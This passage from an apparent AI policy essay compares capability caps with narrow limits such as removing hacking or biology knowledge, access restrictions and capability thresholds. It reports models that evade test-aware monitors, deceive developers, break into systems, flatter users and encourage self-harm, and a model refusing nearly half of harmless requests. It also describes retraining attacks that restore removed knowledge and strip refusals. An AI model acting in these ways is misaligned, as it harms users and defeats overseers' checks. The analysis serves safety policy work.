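People who accept all three premises can still favor different policies. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 and many prominent AI researchers signed, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Altman and Brockman would allow progress in steps, and Amodei asks for a slower pace. Which policy people favor depends largely on how long they think it will take to learn to control much more capable systems. If it takes a year or two, slowing down may be enough, but if it takes decades, a slower pace only postpones the problem.

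### Delayed benefits and rivals who don't comply

A cap would delay any benefits of the systems it prohibits. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A year's delay would do irreversible harm to patients who died before a cure arrived.

How much this counts against a cap depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a one-year delay would lead to 10 million deaths, and an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 800. Bensinger and colleagues would consider that a very low threshold. Someone who puts the whole risk below one in 800 would reject the delay, and so would someone who thinks developers would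 learn nothing useful about safety during the extra year.

How much people lose under a cap also depends on what it limits. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, so people would get more use out of existing models while they waited for better ones. But the extra computing power wouldn't help a patient whose cure requires a model that doesn't exist yet.

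A second objection is that a cap gives power to those who ignore it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in 2023 that superintelligence becomes cheaper to build every year and that more groups are trying to build it. They said that stopping them all would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Amodei grants that if careful developers hold back, authoritarian governments may end up controlling AI.

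The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow China. This is plausible to the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models or steal American methods. For the same reason, a cap on research works better than a cap on models, since it leaves less for others to copy. But China would slow less than the US, so the American lead would shrink, and the US could delay for only a limited time before losing it.

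A longer delay would need an agreement that includes China. Such an agreement is more practical than the 2023 essay suggests, because chip production is concentrated and governments would have to monitor only large collections of advanced chips, not everyone who owns a computer. As methods improve, however, smaller collections become dangerous, and monitoring has to become more intrusive. The objection is therefore weak against a cap of a year or two and gets stronger the longer a cap has to last.

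### What would count as a reason to lift it?

Nobody has agreed on what evidence would justify raising a general cap. Stein-Perlman, who supports slowing AI down, says we don't know how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and are unlikely to find out soon. Pachocki wants developers to agree in advance on a concrete milestone. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the limits would hold until companies understood what their models were doing and had better tools for watching them, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

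A new monitor might catch every bad action in tests and still miss bad actions by a model that can tell when it is being tested. The Statement on Superintelligence avoids this problem by asking for scientific consensus, but doesn't say what would persuade the scientists. Without a standard of proof, a cap may last indefinitely because nobody can show that it is safe to lift, or end early because companies and governments lose patience.

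Leicht worries about halting progress and then resuming from a worse position, and considers this a blunder. Rivals might have caught up by then, or developers might have stored up methods for a sudden jump. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* adds that a pause can come too early. Safety researchers learn most from systems that resemble the dangerous ones, so the extra time is less useful if those systems are still far off.

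That essay recommends adjustable limits, such as a cap that rises at a chosen rate or a tax that can be raised and lowered. Regulators would then never have to make a single all-or-nothing decision to resume, and they could slow the cap's rise if incidents became more frequent. But a cap that rises on schedule will eventually allow systems that nobody knows how to control, unless someone has the authority to stop the increase. Whoever has that authority would face the same question about evidence.

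Supporters of a cap can reply that regulators often demand evidence before anyone knows how to produce it, which gives companies a reason to find out. Under Altman and Brockman's plan, a company that couldn't demonstrate its safeguards would have to wait, so it would have a commercial reason to look for better ways to demonstrate them. This incentive is valuable, but companies would also have a reason to persuade the examiner to accept weak evidence, and the plan doesn't name an examiner who could resist that pressure.

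### Are institutions the real bottleneck?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question the focus on capability. They consider AI transformative, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast it transforms society. For instance, a hospital that gets a better diagnostic model still has to retrain its staff, change its procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. If they are right, halving the pace of capability gains might hardly change the pace of AI's effects.

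They would manage the risks with a broad set of defences, of which they consider society's resilience the most neglected. Resilience doesn't require anyone to measure general capability or get every developer to comply. Secure software resists an attack whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or an escaped model. In April, Altman also called for defences that work against any pathogen and for using AI to secure critical infrastructure.

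Organisational bottlenecks offer less protection against a loss of control. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so without anyone having to adopt them first. AI research also takes place inside companies eager to use their own products, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop this research from accelerating further over the next year. Kapoor and colleagues regard AI self-improvement as an open question that needs more evidence, so they don't rule out this exception to their view.

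A cap could also provide time to build resilience. Leicht opposes a pause but sees the point of pacing as slowing down when progress would otherwise overwhelm institutions. Caps and resilience compete mainly for political attention. A government that expects the main harms to come from misuse and disruption at work has good reason to put resilience first, but one that expects AI research to be automated within a year or two can't rely on reforms that take a decade.

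## Limits on particular dangerous capabilities

Developers and governments can also limit one dangerous skill, such as hacking, and leave a model's other abilities alone. This can mean that a developer keeps the skill out of the model, restricts who may use it, or adds safeguards once the model reaches a capability threshold. Only keeping the skill out makes the model itself less capable.

### Taking hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

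Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November, so anyone can download and modify it. During development, the model became steadily better at breaking into software, though Moonshot hadn't intended this. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

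Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model supplies. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the score of the previous model, K3.

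| Model | Tasks solved | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| K3 | 33.3% | −0.69 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 1.45 |
| K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 2.25 |

Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro scored 57.2 points higher than K3. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth of the gain. In log-odds, they removed 0.80 of a 2.95 gain, or about 27%. They also doubled the share of tasks the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%.

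The loss is easier to judge when converted into time. K3 came out about three months before K3.1 Pro. If the skill grew steadily over those months, the cuts set it back by only about two weeks measured in points, or three and a half weeks measured in log-odds.

Moonshot set its limit relative to other models rather than aiming for a low score. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Moonshot, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above this rival to below it. This aim needs only an ordinal scale, because it depends only on which model is ahead. But the limit rises whenever another company releases a model that is better at hacking, so it never rules out any particular level of skill.

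The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested the released model, K3.1 Pro, on simulated company networks. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that it completed a full attack on a small network in 3 of 10 attempts, at about $42 per success. Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 2 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better, and the networks had no human defenders. Neither model broke into AISI's hardest network, though two OpenAI models have. Still, K3.1 Pro, which had its hacking data removed, performed about as well in these tests as a model that Anthropic considers too risky to offer without access controls.

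### Filtering biology: "Deep Ignorance"

Removing biological knowledge has worked better, at least in small models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They kept text related to biological threats out of some models' training data. They used fairly harmless facts from neighbouring fields, such as virology, as a stand-in for real weapons knowledge.

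The filter worked like this:

1. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 research papers on these topics.
2. Software flagged every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training data.
3. The strict version of the filter deleted all flagged documents. A milder version passed them to a classifier, a small model trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, and deleted only those it rejected.

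The researchers tested the models' knowledge in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, a model is given four options and picks one. In the other, it is given each option separately, and the researchers check which one it assigns the highest probability.

| Model | Threat-related biology, multiple choice | Threat-related biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
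| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Milder filter | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | |

The strict filter reduced the model to guessing when the answer options were hidden, but in multiple choice it removed only 7.6 of the 18 points above guessing, or 42%. Some of the remaining points may come from skill at taking tests. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original benchmark. The team excluded questions that other models could guess, but subtler clues may have remained. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, found a similar dependence on format when they tried to remove knowledge from models that were already trained, and none of their methods held up.

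Anyone who downloads a filtered model can try to teach it the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with about 305 million tokens from papers of the kind the filter was meant to remove. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. But the attack took only 17 hours on two graphics processors and used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. The researchers think getting good data would be an attacker's main obstacle, since the papers and questions they used had cost over $200,000 to assemble.

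Later studies measure removal by the computing power it wastes or by the effort needed to undo it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous capability and removed single tokens instead of whole documents from the training data. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents raised that fraction to about 1/30. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by training a model to predict medical text badly while it learned from everything else. Restoring its predictions took over 20 times as much medical text as restoring those of a model that had only been filtered.

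These factors are on a ratio scale, but they don't measure how much medicine the models know. A model trained with many times more computing power can be only modestly more capable, because prediction error falls slowly as training grows. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models got larger, which is encouraging, but K3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as their largest model.

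Filtering doesn't always work, either. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that it was ineffective in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. They conclude that filters seem to last when they cover a whole scientific field, but not when they cover a niche topic or a tendency such as rudeness.

Moonshot's cuts may have achieved so little because of the kind of skill they targeted. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, whereas breaking into a program draws heavily on general programming ability. The cuts may also have come too late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to train a large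 model from the start without security material.

### One model, two sets of users

Anthropic leaves dangerous capabilities in the model and controls who can use them. In November 2026 it released one model under two names, as its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

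Most tests count a refusal as a failure, so Fable could score far below Mythos on hacking even though the two are the same model. A cap on what developers may train would therefore have to use Mythos's score, while a cap on what the public may use could use Fable's, as long as nobody can get around the safeguards.

Safeguards sometimes block harmless requests and fail to stop harmful ones. Fable 5.1 refused nearly half of its attempts at the harmless series in C-test ONE, and Rathi and Radford note that people have found easy ways past companies' filters. A company may also approve the wrong customer, and anyone who stole the model's weights would get its full capability.

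Access restrictions also lose their effect once someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, and K3.1 Pro's weights followed about five months later. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten for most of 2025. So Anthropic's approved customers have perhaps half a year to find and repair flaws before anyone can look for them with an equally good model.

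Developers may be able to combine restriction and removal. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into separate parts of a model, called experts, which the developer removes before delivery. Training the complete model further and then removing these experts left less of the hazardous knowledge than methods that alter the weights directly. A developer could presumably give vetted customers the complete model and publish the version without those experts.

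### Could anyone measure a capability threshold?

With a capability threshold, a developer commits in advance to adding safeguards once a model can do a specified thing. Three examples show how much the wording varies:

| Company and year | The threshold | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | The model can "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, making or using weapons of mass destruction | A unit for "significantly" |
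| Google DeepMind, 2025 | The model can help cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks to a tenth or less | An agreed starting cost |
| Anthropic, 2026 | AI research progresses at twice its earlier sustained pace, plausibly because of automation | An agreed measure of progress |

O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic's weapons threshold, which refers to people with basic scientific training. The formula that Romero and colleagues use for ADeLe could give this threshold a unit. If one in 1,000 such people could complete some step towards a weapon alone, and one in 100 could with the model's help, the step would fall from level 3 to level 2 for this group. Anthropic would still have to decide how many levels count as significant. Researchers could estimate both shares in a controlled trial with a harmless substitute task, but measuring a share as small as one in 1,000 takes thousands of participants.

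The cyberattack threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* fits a ratio scale because evaluators can measure costs in money. If a hired team charged $5,000 for the attack that cost AISI $42, the model would have cut the cost by a factor of about 120. However, a small network without defenders isn't a high-impact target. The result also depends on the starting cost, which is lower if attackers already use last year's AI tools. The next model may then never reduce it by another factor of ten. Three successive models could each cut the cost to a third, making attacks 27 times cheaper in total, without any of them crossing the threshold. To prevent this, the framework would have to measure every model against the cost in one particular year.

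Anthropic's research threshold also names a ratio, but METR's estimates of the speed-up were too uncertain to settle whether the company had reached it.

Vague wording matters less for a threshold than it would for a cap, because a company can reasonably act on a suspicion when the consequence is extra filtering rather than a halt to training. In 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model had reached the weapons threshold. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

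### Attackers and defenders need the same skills

Security teams often write a working attack to test whether a flaw is serious and whether their repair worked. A model that can't write these attacks is less useful to them. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the harmful uses of such skills from the beneficial ones.

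Removing the skill takes it away from defenders as well as attackers. Access restrictions can favour defenders, but mostly large ones. The volunteers who maintain an old but widely used program may never apply for Mythos, and they may gain the most from an open model. A reasonable compromise is to give defenders early access and release comparable open models later. This works only if defenders fix most of the serious flaws before the open release, which is doubtful for neglected software.

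The trade-off favors strict limits more in biology than in hacking. Few people need detailed help with making a virus more dangerous, and most of those who do work at institutions that a company can check. A software fix can also reach millions of computers within days, while a new vaccine takes much longer to reach as many people.

### Can a model get the skill back?

When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract into the prompt, their filtered models could still use it to answer questions about dangerous biology. An AI agent with a search tool could look up such papers by itself. The researchers point out that someone who can find a paper with a search tool doesn't need a model to read it. That is a good reply when someone needs a single fact, but it is much weaker when a project requires combining hundreds of papers, because an agent could save a novice months of study.

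Another method, called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of a topic. Adding it to the filtered models made them much worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

A capable model might also work out information that was missing from its training data. K3.1 Pro's 81% may partly reflect this, since a model that understands an operating system well can infer how to misuse it. If so, removing hacking data will become less effective as models get better at programming. Scientific facts are harder to reconstruct, because someone had to discover many of them in a laboratory.

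Developers can't undo a mistake in a model after releasing its weights. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download over three million times a month. Users of an open model can also switch off any filters around it and train away its refusals. Of the three measures, only removal still has any effect after publication.

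This is a strong reason to test a model before its weights are published. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for 12 days before publishing the weights, and AISI published its results about five weeks after that. Waiting for such a test would have delayed the release by a few weeks, but finding a problem after the release would have been of little use.

### Persuasion and other candidates

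OpenAI once proposed a limit on persuasion. Under its 2023 *Preparedness Framework*, it would not release a model that still rated "high" after safeguards. For persuasion, "high" meant being as effective as a "country-wide change agent". No scale in use measures persuasion in such a unit. In practice, OpenAI had models answer posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. It then estimated how often readers would find a random reply from the model more persuasive than a random human reply. In early 2025, the estimates for its models were roughly 80% to 90%.

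Scores on this measure cannot exceed 100%, but Elo ratings from direct contests between models could extend the scale. A success rate of 85% against the average human reply would be a lead of about 300 Elo points. The ratings would still measure only whether readers like an argument, not whether it changes how they vote or spend their money. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and left it to other policies, but that September Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model would reach if it could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

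Preventing a model from learning to persuade is probably impossible, because it can learn this from almost any text in which people argue. The EU's AI Act instead bans certain uses, including manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. Enforcing such a ban requires evidence of harm, but not a measure of how persuasive the model is.

Governments have also taken an interest in AI for code-breaking and cyberattacks. Martin reports that Anthropic announced in December that it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption, after reports of pressure from the US National Security Agency. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. Rules like these are based on a task instead of a score, so they don't require choosing a scale. But whoever writes them must specify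 how they apply to a general-purpose model that can do that task and thousands of others.

### What a narrow limit costs

A narrow limit leaves most of a model's benefits intact. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering added less than 1% to the computing power used in training, and the average on the four general tests hardly changed. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. This doesn't prove that the cuts left its other abilities unharmed, since that would require a comparison with the uncut version, but the model is clearly still useful. A general cap would rule out a new medical model along with a new hacking model, so people who want only to prevent misuse have good reason to prefer narrow limits.

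The argument for narrow limits is weaker for people who worry about losing control of AI. A model that lacks facts about viruses can still deceive its developers or speed up AI research, and nobody knows which training documents to delete to prevent that. Narrow limits also cover only the dangers someone has thought of. Moonshot noticed its model getting better at hacking because it was testing for that skill, but a skill no one tests for could grow unnoticed.
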